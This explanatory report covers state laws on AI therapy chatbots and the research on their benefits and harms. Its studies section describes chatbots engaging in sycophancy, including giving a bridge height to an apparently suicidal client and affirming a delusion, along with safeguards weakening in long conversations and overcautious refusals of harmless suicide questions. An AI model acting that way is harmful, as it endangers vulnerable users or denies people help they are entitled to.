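In August 2025, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation into Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio over claims that they market themselves as mental health tools. His office demanded internal records to see whether the companies had broken consumer protection laws on fraudulent claims and misrepresentations about privacy. Lopopolo reports that the investigation grew out of an earlier one into how Character.AI handles minors' data. Texas does not appear to have announced a result.

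The advantage of the Texas approach over Pennsylvania's is that internal records could show how many people use therapist characters and what the company knew about them, while an undercover chat shows only what one character said to one person. But companies rarely hand over such records quickly, and a case built on them can take years.

Other states have sued under consumer protection law, mostly without relying on rules about therapy:

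| Action | Started | Law used | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas investigation of Meta AI Studio and Character.AI | August 2025 | Consumer protection | No public result |
| Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies and its founders | January 2026 | Consumer protection | No known ruling |
| Pennsylvania's suit against Character Technologies | May 2026 | Medical licensing | No known ruling; company in bankruptcy |
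| Florida's suit against OpenAI | June 2026 | Consumer protection | No ruling by late October |
| Suits by at least six other states against OpenAI | October 2026 | Consumer protection | No ruling by late October |

The Kentucky suit alleges that Character.AI exposed minors to harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026). The details of the OpenAI cases come from *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of court records by the maker of a wellness app. Moen found that no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or injury. The *Garcia* case, over the death of Sewell Setzer, can no longer lead to such a ruling, because the plaintiffs permanently dismissed it on October 15 after their settlement received its final approvals.

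Consumer protection law lets a state act against a general-purpose chatbot without showing that it provides therapy. In a case over ChatGPT, for example, a prosecutor would only have to show that OpenAI misled or mistreated its customers. These cases may therefore never establish whether an AI is allowed to counsel people.

### What regulators have trouble reaching

The Illinois act protects "the public in this State", so it bans a California company from offering an AI therapist to people in Illinois but apparently doesn't ban a Chicago company from offering one only to people in Ohio.

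Companies usually estimate where users are from their internet addresses or app store accounts, and both can be wrong. Someone who lives in Indiana might open an app at work in Chicago, and a user can avoid a block by hiding their location with a virtual private network. The act doesn't specify how hard a company must try to keep Illinois users out. An honest effort should at least reduce any fine, since the department has to consider the circumstances.

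A developer abroad is harder to punish. Illinois could hold a hearing and issue an order, but if the developer has no property in the United States, the state would need a foreign court to collect any fine, and courts often refuse to do this for another country. The state could ask Apple or Google to remove the app from their stores, but the act doesn't mention app stores, and it is unclear whether a store "offers" therapy by distributing someone else's app. There may be no company involved when a person downloads a free AI model, runs it at home and tells it to act as a therapist.

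The biggest obstacle to enforcement is probably that the conversations are private. Licensing boards can't listen in on human therapists' sessions either, but they know who the therapists are, and clients can complain to them. Chatbot users may not know that the chatbot is illegal or that they can report it to a state agency. If they like it, they have no reason to complain. In the deaths that led to lawsuits, the parents came forward.

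Pennsylvania has tried to make it easier to report chatbots that may be practicing a profession without a license. The governor announced a reporting process in February 2026, and the Department of State now takes reports through a form, a hotline and an email address. It also has a 12-member task force to review the matter. Users have created more than 18 million characters on Character.AI alone, according to the state's complaint. Most of them have nothing to do with health, but there are clearly too many for the state to check one at a time.

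Undercover chats also show investigators only part of what users see. A chatbot can answer the same question differently on different days, and it may behave differently after months of conversation than in the first hour, so investigators could miss a problem that affects only long-term users.

The companies do hold the conversations, and Character.AI's sale now includes its users' chats. In November, 42 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to reject a plan to auction chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). They said that users, including minors, had shared personal thoughts with "therapist" and "physician" characters. All seven states on Ruder's list joined the request, judging by the names in Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, but Texas did not.

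The company replies that it is not selling the histories to a data buyer, and that they will move with the platform so that users can keep their accounts. It also says the new owner will not receive the accounts of users under 18. But the attorneys general said in their October filing that the company had probably recorded many minors as adults, in which case those children's conversations could be transferred too.

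## Does AI therapy work, and how often does it go dangerously wrong?

In trials, AI therapists have eased depression slightly over a few weeks, but the evidence that they help with anxiety is weaker. In a 2026 trial, patients who got written feedback from an AI improved about as much as those who got it from human therapists, but the trial was too small to show that the two work equally well. Nobody knows how often AI therapists do serious harm. In one well-known test, chatbots gave inappropriate replies to clients with serious symptoms about a fifth of the time, but the researchers chose hard cases and companies have since replaced the models.

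### The Therabot trial

The best-known evidence for AI therapy comes from Dartmouth College, where Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues tested a chatbot called Therabot and published the results in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. Therabot is generative, meaning it composes its own replies, whereas Woebot used scripted ones. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) calls the study the first clinical trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot.

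The researchers recruited 210 US adults who had symptoms of major depression or generalized anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Many had more than one of these problems. According to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent review of the trial, 68% had depression, 55% had anxiety and 42% were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 participants to use Therabot and 104 to a waitlist.

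For four weeks, Therabot sent its users a daily prompt to talk. For the next four weeks, they could still use it but got no prompts. The average user sent 260 messages and spent about six hours on the app, which Dartmouth equates to eight therapy sessions. Therabot replied using a language model that the team had trained on expert-curated conversations based on cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT). If a user mentioned suicide, the app showed a button to call 911 or a crisis line.

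The researchers measured depression with the PHQ-9, a nine-question form that gives a score from 0 to 27. Scores fell in both groups:

| Average change in depression score | Therabot | Waitlist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | −6.13 | −2.63 | 3.50 |
| After 8 weeks | −7.93 | −4.22 | 3.71 |

Dartmouth's headline result is a 51% fall in depression symptoms among people who used Therabot. That figure compares users with their own earlier scores, so it includes improvement that would have happened anyway. The waitlist group improved by more than half as much in eight weeks without the chatbot. Therabot's effect is better measured by the difference between the two groups' improvements, which was about 3.7 points. That is still useful, though it is less than the five-point fall that clinicians generally regard as mattering to a patient.

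The results for the other two conditions are usually given as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. After four weeks, the effect was 0.84 for anxiety and 0.82 for concerns about weight. Both effects are large, but the estimates are imprecise. At eight weeks, the plausible range for weight concerns ran from 0.07, almost no effect, to 1.18.

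Staff reviewed every reply, but only after Therabot had sent it. They contacted users 13 times to correct inappropriate replies and stepped in another 15 times because of concerns about someone's safety.

The 13 corrections provide one of the few measured error rates for an AI therapist with real patients. Users sent roughly 27,600 messages, so if Therabot answered each one once, staff corrected about one reply in 2,100. That is also about one correction for every eight users over eight weeks. An inappropriate reply isn't necessarily dangerous, and Heinz said the team did not often see serious problems. But at a similar rate per user, an app with a million users would produce over 100,000 inappropriate replies in eight weeks, and most companies don't have staff who call users to correct mistakes.

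Heinz concluded that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeats the team's warning that such systems can become dangerous to people in crisis if no clinician oversees them. Supporters and opponents of the state bans can therefore both fairly cite the Therabot trial.

The participants were also not typical of people who need help. They had volunteered to try an AI therapist, and about 60% had at least a bachelor's degree. About a quarter were already receiving medication or therapy. Participants knew which group they were in, which could have affected their answers to questions about their mood.

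### What a waitlist comparison cannot show

A waitlist group shows how people would have changed without the treatment. This matters because people tend to join a trial when they feel especially bad, and many then improve on their own. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had no such group in their pilot study of a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash. They followed 305 adults who used it between May and September 2025. The study can show whether people are willing to use the chatbot, but not whether it made them better. In the Therabot trial, the whole eight-point fall in depression scores would have seemed to come from the chatbot if there had been no waitlist group.

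But comparing a treatment with a waitlist can't show which part of the treatment worked. Therabot's users got daily reminders, a place to write about their feelings, and the expectation that they would improve. Any of these might help, even if the chatbot were a poor therapist. People on a waitlist also know they have missed out, and some may put off looking for other help because they expect to get the app soon, which would make the treatment look better than it is.

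Researchers can avoid much of this problem by giving the comparison group something else to do, such as a different chatbot or a self-help course. Several trials published in 2026 did this, and the advantage of AI therapy mostly shrank or disappeared.

### A therapy app against ChatGPT

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy app with the kind of chatbot that people already use. The researchers assigned 147 adults to one of three groups for three weeks. One group used ChatMind, an app that guides users toward small, practical steps, an approach called solution-focused therapy. A second group talked to ChatGPT (mostly running GPT-4o at the time) about whatever was bothering them, and the third group did neither.

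Both chatbots lowered depression scores on the PHQ-9 compared with no treatment, with effect sizes of 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither made a statistically significant difference to anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression. The two chatbots did not differ significantly on any of these measures, and their depression results were about 0.2 points apart. However, 62% of ChatGPT users finished all their sessions, compared with 39% of ChatMind users.

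This pilot study could easily have missed a modest difference between the two chatbots. It also excluded people in psychiatric treatment, so it doesn't show how either chatbot would handle a severe illness. Still, its results are awkward for both sides of the debate over bans. They don't support app makers' claim that their products are better than general-purpose chatbots, and ChatGPT, which the bans mostly don't restrict, did about as well even though it wasn't designed as a therapist.

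### AI feedback against human feedback

Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) compared AI with human therapists directly in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*. They enrolled 263 adults, most of whom took a nine-week online CBT course. Participants did exercises such as gradually facing social situations they feared, and some received written comments on their work about once a week.

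Two groups got comments from a human and two got comments from an AI, and the researchers deliberately told one group in each pair the wrong source. A fifth group took the course with no comments, and a sixth stayed on a waitlist. The AI comments came from OpenAI models, mainly GPT-5.1 in the later part of the trial. A licensed psychologist read each AI comment before it was sent and changed none of them.

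People who got AI comments ended with social anxiety scores 1.15 points worse than people who got human comments, on a scale of 0 to 68, a tiny difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had set a limit of 3.32 points for calling the AI "non-inferior", meaning not meaningfully worse than a human. But the AI group's scores could plausibly have been up to 5.91 points worse, so they could not rule out a meaningful difference. They had planned for 480 participants but stopped early, and barely half of the people who got comments completed the final questionnaire.

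The researchers estimated a 79% chance that the difference was too small to matter, a 17% chance that AI feedback was meaningfully worse, and a 4% chance that it was meaningfully better. I would trust those numbers more if the team had registered the trial before it started instead of in its final month.

<br>

Together, the course groups finished 13.6 points better than the waitlist, a very large effect. But the group that took the course without comments did about as well as the groups that got them, with no detectable benefit from the comments. AI and human comments may have produced similar results because neither mattered much.

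Before the trial began, 74% of participants rated human feedback as more credible than AI feedback. But telling them that their feedback came from a human or an AI made no detectable difference to their symptoms or to how well they felt they were working with whoever wrote to them. Reports of negative effects were also similar between the groups.

A psychologist checked every AI message and the AI never talked freely with a patient, so this arrangement is closer to what Illinois lets therapists do than to what it forbids. The trial also compared the AI with fairly inexperienced therapists, since 10 of the 13 were psychology students in their final semester.

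### What the pooled trials show

*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many trials, from the Journal of Medical Internet Research. It covers 20 randomized trials of generative AI. On average, the chatbots reduced depression by 0.21 on a scale much like Cohen's d, or a little over one point on the PHQ-9 if scores vary as much as they did in the Therabot trial. A more cautious statistical method widened the plausible range to include no effect. The effect on anxiety was 0.14, which was not statistically significant.

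The underlying trials were mostly weak. The reviewers judged 14 of the 20 to have a high risk of bias and only two to have a low risk. Few trials followed people for more than three months or reported much about safety.

Another meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, found a larger effect on depression, 0.40 across ten studies, but almost no effect on anxiety, 0.03 across eight studies. The two depression estimates are compatible because their plausible ranges overlap. A 2023 meta-analysis by Pim Cuijpers and colleagues put the effect of human-delivered CBT on depression at about 0.8 against control groups. Many of those control groups were waitlists, so the real gap between human and AI therapy is probably smaller than the difference between these estimates.

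The choice of comparison group matters among students too. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, found that chatbots helped university students when the comparison group got little or nothing, but found no reliable benefit over another conversational program. People who are pregnant or have recently given birth may not benefit at all, according to Shroff (2026) in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*.

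It is also unclear whether the benefits last. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis that found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety three months later. It also repeats a popular statistic that only 16% of chatbots based on large language models have been rigorously tested for effectiveness. The original 2025 review counted studies, not products, so the figure means that most research on these chatbots was still at an early stage. The share of products on sale that have been tested in a good trial could well be lower.

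### The Stanford-led study of stigma and unsafe replies

Trials measure average improvement, so they can miss a rare but terrible reply. Safety researchers instead write messages from imaginary clients and check how a model answers.

The best-known study of this kind is *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore et al., 2025). The Stanford-led team first tested models for stigma by giving them short descriptions of people with different conditions and asking questions such as whether the model would be willing to work closely with the person. The models' answers showed more stigma toward people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than toward people with depression. A therapist with the same attitudes might discourage a client from staying in treatment.

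The researchers then tested replies to clients who showed signs of suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Models including GPT-4o replied inappropriately about a fifth of the time. When a client who had just lost a job asked about tall bridges, a commercial therapy chatbot expressed sympathy and then gave the height of one. Some models also went along with a client's delusion of being dead. Moore and colleagues think sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, is a likely cause of such mistakes.

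Sixteen human therapists given the same messages replied appropriately 93% of the time, which shows that the test was passable, though the therapists made mistakes too. But the test used only a small set of messages, and a different set could have produced quite different percentages. It's also unclear how well a single reply predicts a whole conversation, since a therapist or a chatbot might notice the danger a moment later.

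Moore and colleagues also argue that AI can't form a real therapeutic alliance, the bond of trust between therapist and client, because it has no identity and nothing at stake. Yet Therabot's users rated their alliance with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists. Both could be true, because a questionnaire measures whether a client feels understood, and Moore and colleagues claim something is missing even if the client feels that way. The client's experience and symptoms seem more relevant to whether a treatment works. But a therapist with something to lose may be more careful in a crisis, which a questionnaire would not capture.

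### Answers to questions about suicide

In August 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research organization RAND published a study in Psychiatric Services of how chatbots answer questions about suicide. They wrote 30 questions, and 13 clinicians rated how risky it would be to answer each one directly. A question about suicide statistics might be low risk, while one about how to carry out a suicide would be very high risk. The team asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini every question 100 times each, which produced 9,000 answers.

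ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini never directly answered the questions that the clinicians considered very high risk, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very low-risk ones. But the chatbots did not reliably distinguish between the intermediate levels of risk, so they sometimes gave direct answers to questions that clinicians thought were dangerous. Gemini was much less likely to answer, even when the question was harmless. Refusing more often is safer in one respect, but it also turns away a worried parent who wants basic facts about suicide.

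RAND's questions were asked singly, with no conversation history, whereas Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT failed over months of conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. A chatbot could therefore answer all of RAND's questions well and still fail in long conversations with the users who depend on it most.

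### Whether newer models do better

In October 2025, OpenAI reported large improvements in its own tests of a GPT-5 update developed with help from more than 170 clinicians. In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the August version. In conversations involving psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, the rate rose from 27% to 92%.

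OpenAI wrote the test, defined a good answer and used automated grading, so these scores are weaker evidence than an outside audit would be. Good answers are also hard to define, and clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, the improvement on psychosis is too large to attribute only to how a good answer was defined.

Moore and colleagues found that larger and newer models were no safer, but they tested models from before GPT-5, so that conclusion could easily be out of date. Their results do suggest that safety doesn't improve automatically as models become more capable. OpenAI's large gain came from training aimed at this specific problem.

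The risk can depend as much on which company's chatbot a person uses as on the model's age. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a study in which 16 physicians graded 888 chatbot answers to general medical questions, which were not about mental health. They judged 21.6% of Claude's answers problematic, compared with 43.2% of Llama's.

More cautious models can create a different problem by interfering with treatment. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for trauma, clients repeatedly revisit painful memories, and some distress is part of the process. A model that offers reassurance or a hotline number whenever a client gets upset could stop the treatment from working, even though it would look safe in a test like RAND's. An April 2026 study by BN and colleagues examined this problem by giving four generative models 250 prolonged exposure scenarios at four levels of severity.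 The researchers also had the models help imaginary clients question their own negative thoughts, in 146 scenarios that therapists had selected and 29 versions that were more severe.

A chatbot can also be safe without being a good therapist. PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* describes an experiment in which a second AI model monitored each session and signaled when the chatbot should move to the next stage. Trained graduate students rated the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, a standard measure of therapist skill. The chatbot could run a basic session but had trouble adapting to the individual client.

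### Distress and harm in ordinary use

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

OpenAI's figures measure distress among ChatGPT users, not harm caused by the chatbot. About 5% of US adults seriously consider suicide in a given year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal. The figures can't show whether ChatGPT makes people more or less likely to harm themselves, because there is no comparison group of similar people who don't use it.

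The two sets of numbers can't be combined to reliably estimate how many people the updated GPT-5 failed. Multiplying its 9% failure rate by the 1.2 million people a week who showed suicidal intent gives about 108,000, but the true number could be well above or below that. OpenAI chose especially difficult conversations for its test, so the failure rate in ordinary ones should be lower. However, one person may send dozens of messages, giving the model many chances to fail.

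Surveys show that most people who use AI for their mental health think it helps them. In 2025, Tony Rousmaniere and colleagues published a survey of US adults with ongoing mental health conditions. Among those who had used language models for support, about 63% said their mental health had improved, and 9% said they had received a harmful or inappropriate reply. In an earlier survey of about 1,000 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts.

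Neither survey had a comparison group, and both probably overstate the benefits. People who had a bad experience may have stopped using the chatbot before anyone could survey them, and the surveys couldn't include anyone who had died. Users may also fail to recognize harm. For example, someone with a delusion would probably be pleased with a chatbot that agreed with it. But 3% of Replika's users would be a large number of people, and it would be a mistake to count the deaths in lawsuits and ignore the people who say a chatbot kept them alive.

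Simulations produce more alarming numbers. BN and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which 34.4% of conversations between popular character chatbots and AI-simulated, emotionally vulnerable users led to measurable deterioration. Nobody knows how closely a simulated user's depression score follows a real person's. The study is a good reason to examine character chatbots more closely, but it does not estimate how many people they harm.

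The broadest recent review of harms was similarly inconclusive. Alexander Diel and colleagues searched five databases and narrowed 3,137 papers to 119, according to SmarterArticles. They identified 22 types of harm, but concluded that it remains unclear how often well-known problems such as sycophancy and invented facts occur and how they affect users.

### Why the trials don't describe ordinary use

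The trials and the safety tests mostly concern different products and different people:

| | In the trials | In ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Adults who volunteered and passed screening | Anyone, including teenagers and people in crisis |
| Product | Usually a purpose-built therapy program | Often a general-purpose or companion chatbot |
| Supervision | Staff or a psychologist in the two most relevant trials | Automated safeguards at most |
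| Length | Three to nine weeks | Sometimes many months |

Hlynsson and colleagues excluded anyone with severe depression, a significant risk of suicide or a suicide attempt in the previous three months. This screening was responsible, but it removed the people most likely to suffer serious harm. Even a large trial could easily miss a harm that affects one user in 10,000, so a good result on average symptoms is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters.

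The safety tests concentrate on suicide and psychosis, while most users probably want help with stress, loneliness or a difficult relationship. Models failed a fifth of the hardest test cases, but that doesn't mean a fifth of ordinary conversations go badly. The evidence suggests a small benefit and a low risk for a mildly anxious adult who uses a chatbot for a few weeks. There is almost no evidence that chatbots help people who are delusional or suicidal, and the tests give real grounds for concern about their use by these people.

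### Error rates among human therapists

Human therapists also make mistakes, but researchers know less than one might expect about how often. Mike Crawford and colleagues published a national survey in 2016 of more than 14,000 people who had received psychological therapy in England and Wales. About 5% said the therapy had lasting bad effects. This is lower than the 9% of AI users who reported a harmful or inappropriate reply, but the two numbers measure different things, since a bad reply may have no lasting effect.

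Therapists are also poor at noticing when their clients are getting worse. In a 2005 study, Corinne Hannan and colleagues asked therapists to predict which of 550 clients would end up worse than when they started. The therapists named three clients, only one of whom was among the 40 who deteriorated. Software that tracks symptoms can catch many of these cases, so AI may be able to help human therapists with this task.

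In the test by Moore and colleagues, still the closest thing to a direct comparison of errors, humans replied inappropriately about 7% of the time and the models about 20%. Current models may have closed much of that gap if OpenAI's later results are roughly right, but nobody has published a test that gives these models and a large group of therapists the same difficult cases.

A flaw in a popular model can affect all its users on the same day, whereas a therapist with a bad habit might affect a few dozen clients at a time, and colleagues or a licensing board may eventually notice. But the model's maker can also correct the flaw for everyone at once.

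## Are bans better than disclosure rules or crisis rules?

Practice bans are poorly suited to preventing deaths like those that helped prompt them, since neither Sewell Setzer nor Adam Raine was using a therapy app. Crisis rules can cover the kinds of chatbot they used. Bans work better against companies that sell untested software as therapy. Utah and New York chose lighter rules in 2025, and California's governor vetoed a ban that the legislature passed in 2026. All these laws are so recent that there is still little evidence of which approach works better.

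### Utah's disclosure law

Governor Spencer Cox signed Utah's HB 452 in March 2025. According to Lopopolo, the law covers chatbots built for private conversations like those a person might have with a licensed counselor, if a reasonable user would think they were getting therapy. It leaves out scripted tools, such as guided meditations, and bots that only help someone find a human therapist.

The chatbot must identify itself as AI before the first conversation, when a user comes back after a week away, and whenever a user asks. Someone who opens the app every day for a year might therefore see the notice only once.

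The rules on data are stricter. A company may not sell users' health details or messages, or share them with outsiders. It must label any ads in a conversation, and it can't use what people type to choose which ads to show. If a user mentions drinking too much, for example, the company can't use that to pick an ad for a rehab clinic. The Illinois ban has no similar rule for consumer chatbots.

HB 452 also gives companies a legal defense against claims that they practiced therapy without a license, if they write a thorough safety policy and file it with the state's consumer protection division. A defense is weaker than immunity because someone can still bring the claim, and the company then has to show that it qualifies. Going by Lopopolo's account, the defense covers only licensing claims, so a family could still sue over a defective product, as Megan Garcia did in Florida.

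This defense helps most when a company openly offers mental health support, because such a company is the most likely to face a licensing claim. The Illinois ban instead gives companies a reason to be vague about what they offer, since it drove out Ash but not the more vaguely described Earkick. But a company can write an excellent policy and still release a poor chatbot, and telling users that they are talking to software does not improve the chatbot's advice.

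### New York's crisis rule

New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025, and applies to AI built to act like a friend or romantic partner. The company must detect signs of possible self-harm and direct the user to a crisis hotline. The chatbot must remind users that it is a machine at the start of each session and every three hours. The state's daily fines go into a suicide-prevention fund.

The reminders are aimed at heavy users. Someone who chats from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m. would see three, while someone who chats for 20 minutes would see one.

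Detecting a crisis is hard because most users are not in one. Suppose a companion chatbot has 100,000 users and 150 of them show explicit signs of planning suicide, the same share that OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT in a given week. If the company's software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it would find 135 and miss 15. It would also flag about 1,000 other users, so only about one in eight flagged users would be at risk. That many false alarms is acceptable if the company responds by showing a phone number, but not if it sends the police.

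A more serious concern is that the hotline number may not be enough. If OpenAI is right that ChatGPT repeatedly urged Adam Raine to seek help, the chatbot did much of what New York requires, and he still died. According to Lopopolo, the law does not regulate the rest of the chatbot's behavior. A companion chatbot could apparently give the hotline number, go back to agreeing that life is hopeless, and still comply.

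### How the approaches fit together

A review by John Shumate and colleagues, which ran to May 2025, covered 143 state bills. According to Chatlani, they sorted the bills into four groups: professional oversight, harm prevention, patient autonomy and data governance.

In that scheme, the practice bans belong under professional oversight and New York's law under harm prevention. Utah's law falls partly under data governance and partly under patient autonomy, since it lets informed adults decide for themselves. The review ended just before Nevada's governor signed the first practice ban, so it shows what legislators were considering but not how bans compare with the alternatives in practice.

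Each approach leaves some problems untouched:

| Problem | Utah | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company sells an AI therapist | Allowed, with disclosures | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A user forgets that the chatbot is software | Notice at first use, after a week away and on request | Notice each session and every three hours | No notice rule |
| A user of a companion chatbot is suicidal | Probably not covered | Detection and referral | Probably not covered |
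| A company sells users' conversations | Forbidden | No known rule | Protects only therapists' records |
| A user confides in a general-purpose chatbot | Probably not covered | Covered only if it counts as a companion | Probably not covered |

A state can combine these rules. California has already adopted several of them, and in 2026 its legislature tried to add a ban.

### What California's SB 903 would have done

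Senator Steve Padilla, a San Diego Democrat, introduced SB 903 in January 2026 under the same title as the Illinois act. The version that the state Senate's business and professions committee considered in April also closely resembled the Illinois ban. It would have prohibited anyone from offering psychotherapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducted it.

That sentence was gone by June. The final text of SB 903 instead bars anyone from advertising or claiming to offer psychotherapy through a companion chatbot, including by calling the chatbot a therapist. On its own, this provision would be a representation ban.

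But SB 903 also had rules for anyone who "provides or facilitates" psychotherapy. They could use AI only for office work and other support, unless a licensed professional reviewed and approved what it did. Without that review, an AI could talk with patients as part of treatment only if the FDA had approved or cleared it for that purpose and it complied with federal health privacy law. A company whose chatbot treated people for depression would be providing psychotherapy, so these rules would have applied to it. The bill was therefore a practice ban too, though a reader has to combine several clauses to see this.

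SB 903 was narrower than the Illinois act. It defined psychotherapy as services to diagnose or treat a mental health or substance use disorder, which left out services that merely improve someone's mental health. It also distinguished general wellness guidance from psychotherapeutic communication. An app that helped people calm down before an exam would probably have been legal.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noticed that the June version of the bill defined "use of artificial intelligence" as support tasks and restricted only those tasks. The bill therefore limited note-taking software but implied that a company could hand psychotherapy over to an AI entirely. Amendments in July closed this gap.

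They also introduced uncertainty by applying the words "review and approval" to live conversation. The bill did not specify whether a psychologist had to approve each message before the AI sent it, as in the Swedish-style online course that Hlynsson and colleagues tested, or whether approving the chatbot once was enough.

### Who backed the bill and who opposed it

The state associations of psychologists, family therapists and behavioral health agencies co-sponsored SB 903 with the National Union of Healthcare Workers. The state PTA, the labor federation and Oakland Privacy also supported it. The opponents included the technology group TechNet, the state Chamber of Commerce, the hospital and medical associations, and the telehealth companies Teladoc and TimelyCare. The committee listed all of them as opposed unless the bill changed.

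The hospitals and doctors worried that the bill would block software that directs patients to the right care. The final text partly addressed this concern by allowing an AI to give a patient a standard questionnaire, score it and send the result to a professional, as long as the AI drew no conclusions from the score.

California's Board of Behavioral Sciences, which would have enforced part of the law, supported the bill if it was amended. The board pointed out that four boards might be responsible for a chatbot that did not claim a particular profession. The final text let the director of the Department of Consumer Affairs choose one.

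The board also reported that it had received only a few complaints about AI in therapy over the previous year. The three it described all concerned human therapists. One had used AI to write notes after the client refused, one had accidentally pasted a client's identifying details into an AI tool, and one had used AI for guidance during a session. The board expected the bill to lead to about 150 more complaints a year about its licensees, and asked for one half-time analyst to handle them. It could not estimate how much work companies' chatbots would create. Enforcement that relies on complaints seems likely to catch careless therapists more often than it catches chatbot companies.

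### The votes and the veto

Hardly anyone in the legislature voted against SB 903. According to the roll calls in LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), the Senate passed it 39–0 in May, the Assembly passed it 74–1 on August 30, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 40–0 the next day. A press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, instead gives the Assembly vote as 71–4.

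Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 903 on September 30, the last day he could. If he had done nothing, the bill would have become law without his signature, under the procedure described in WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. SB 903 passed with far more than that, but overrides are rare and there is no sign of one here.

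The legislative history of SB 903 records Newsom's veto but not his reasons. The bill's opponents had made several arguments, including the hospitals' claim that licensing law already forbids psychotherapy by AI, but the history doesn't show whether he accepted any of them. In 2025 he vetoed a different bill, AB 1064. According to StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots*, he thought that bill went too far and could have effectively banned most chatbot use by young people. That veto is not much of a guide to this one, because SB 903 had no rules aimed at the young.

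Newsom did sign AB 1979, which concerns clinicians who use AI. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) says the session left professional judgment with the clinician. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), a news item based on the governor's announcement, reports that the new health laws let doctors and other licensed providers use their own judgment when AI tools are part of a patient's care. That rule seems to come from AB 1979. For instance, a psychologist could disagree if a clinic's software recommended ending a patient's therapy.

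Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which dealt with protecting clinicians who override such software, on the same day he vetoed SB 903. Clinicians may therefore have the right to disagree with the software but lack the specific protection that would make disagreeing safer. AB 1979 apparently deals with care by professionals, so it does little about a chatbot that operates without one.

California has no practice ban, but it still regulates those chatbots in other ways. AB 489 forbids an AI to pose as a licensed professional, and counts each use of a prohibited term as a separate violation. SB 243, a 2025 law also by Padilla, requires companion chatbots to have a crisis protocol, and lets people harmed by a violation sue for the greater of their losses or $1,000 per violation. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, which adds independent child safety audits and lets harmed children or their parents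 sue.

### Accountability

Supporters of bans argue that a client needs someone to hold responsible. Padilla's fact sheet, which the Board of Behavioral Sciences quotes, says that an AI has none of a licensed professional's legal or ethical duties. Ben Eichert of the healthcare workers' union argued that high-stakes uses of AI require "meaningful human oversight."

The best reply is that a state can hold the company responsible instead. California's SB 243 lets a teenager sue if they were harmed because a companion chatbot lacked a crisis protocol, while the Illinois ban gives a teenager harmed by an AI therapist no right to sue.

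That reply works well for duties that are easy to check, such as giving a warning, but less well for questions of judgment. Whether a treatment plan was reasonable depends on the details of the case, and courts have generations of experience comparing one therapist's decisions with another's in malpractice suits. Until they develop a similar standard for software, requiring a licensed human is a simple way to give them a standard to apply. This is a good argument for holding a professional responsible for AI treatment, but a weaker one for Illinois's rule, which bars therapists from letting an AI talk to clients even when the therapist accepts full responsibility.

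### Vulnerable users and misplaced trust

Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association worries most about children. Chatbots tend to agree with what children tell them, which he says creates "a false sense of intimacy and trust" at an age when judgment is still developing. The Assembly committee cites a survey in which more than 90% of psychiatrists and counselors feared that companion chatbots would increase harms such as social withdrawal and delusions among people in crisis.

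A ban on AI therapists protects these people only if they are using AI therapists. The clinicians in the survey were worried about companion chatbots, and the children whose parents testified to Congress had used companions or ChatGPT. If the aim is to protect teenagers, rules like SB 1119's audits suit that aim better, and they leave a mildly anxious 40-year-old free to use an AI therapist.

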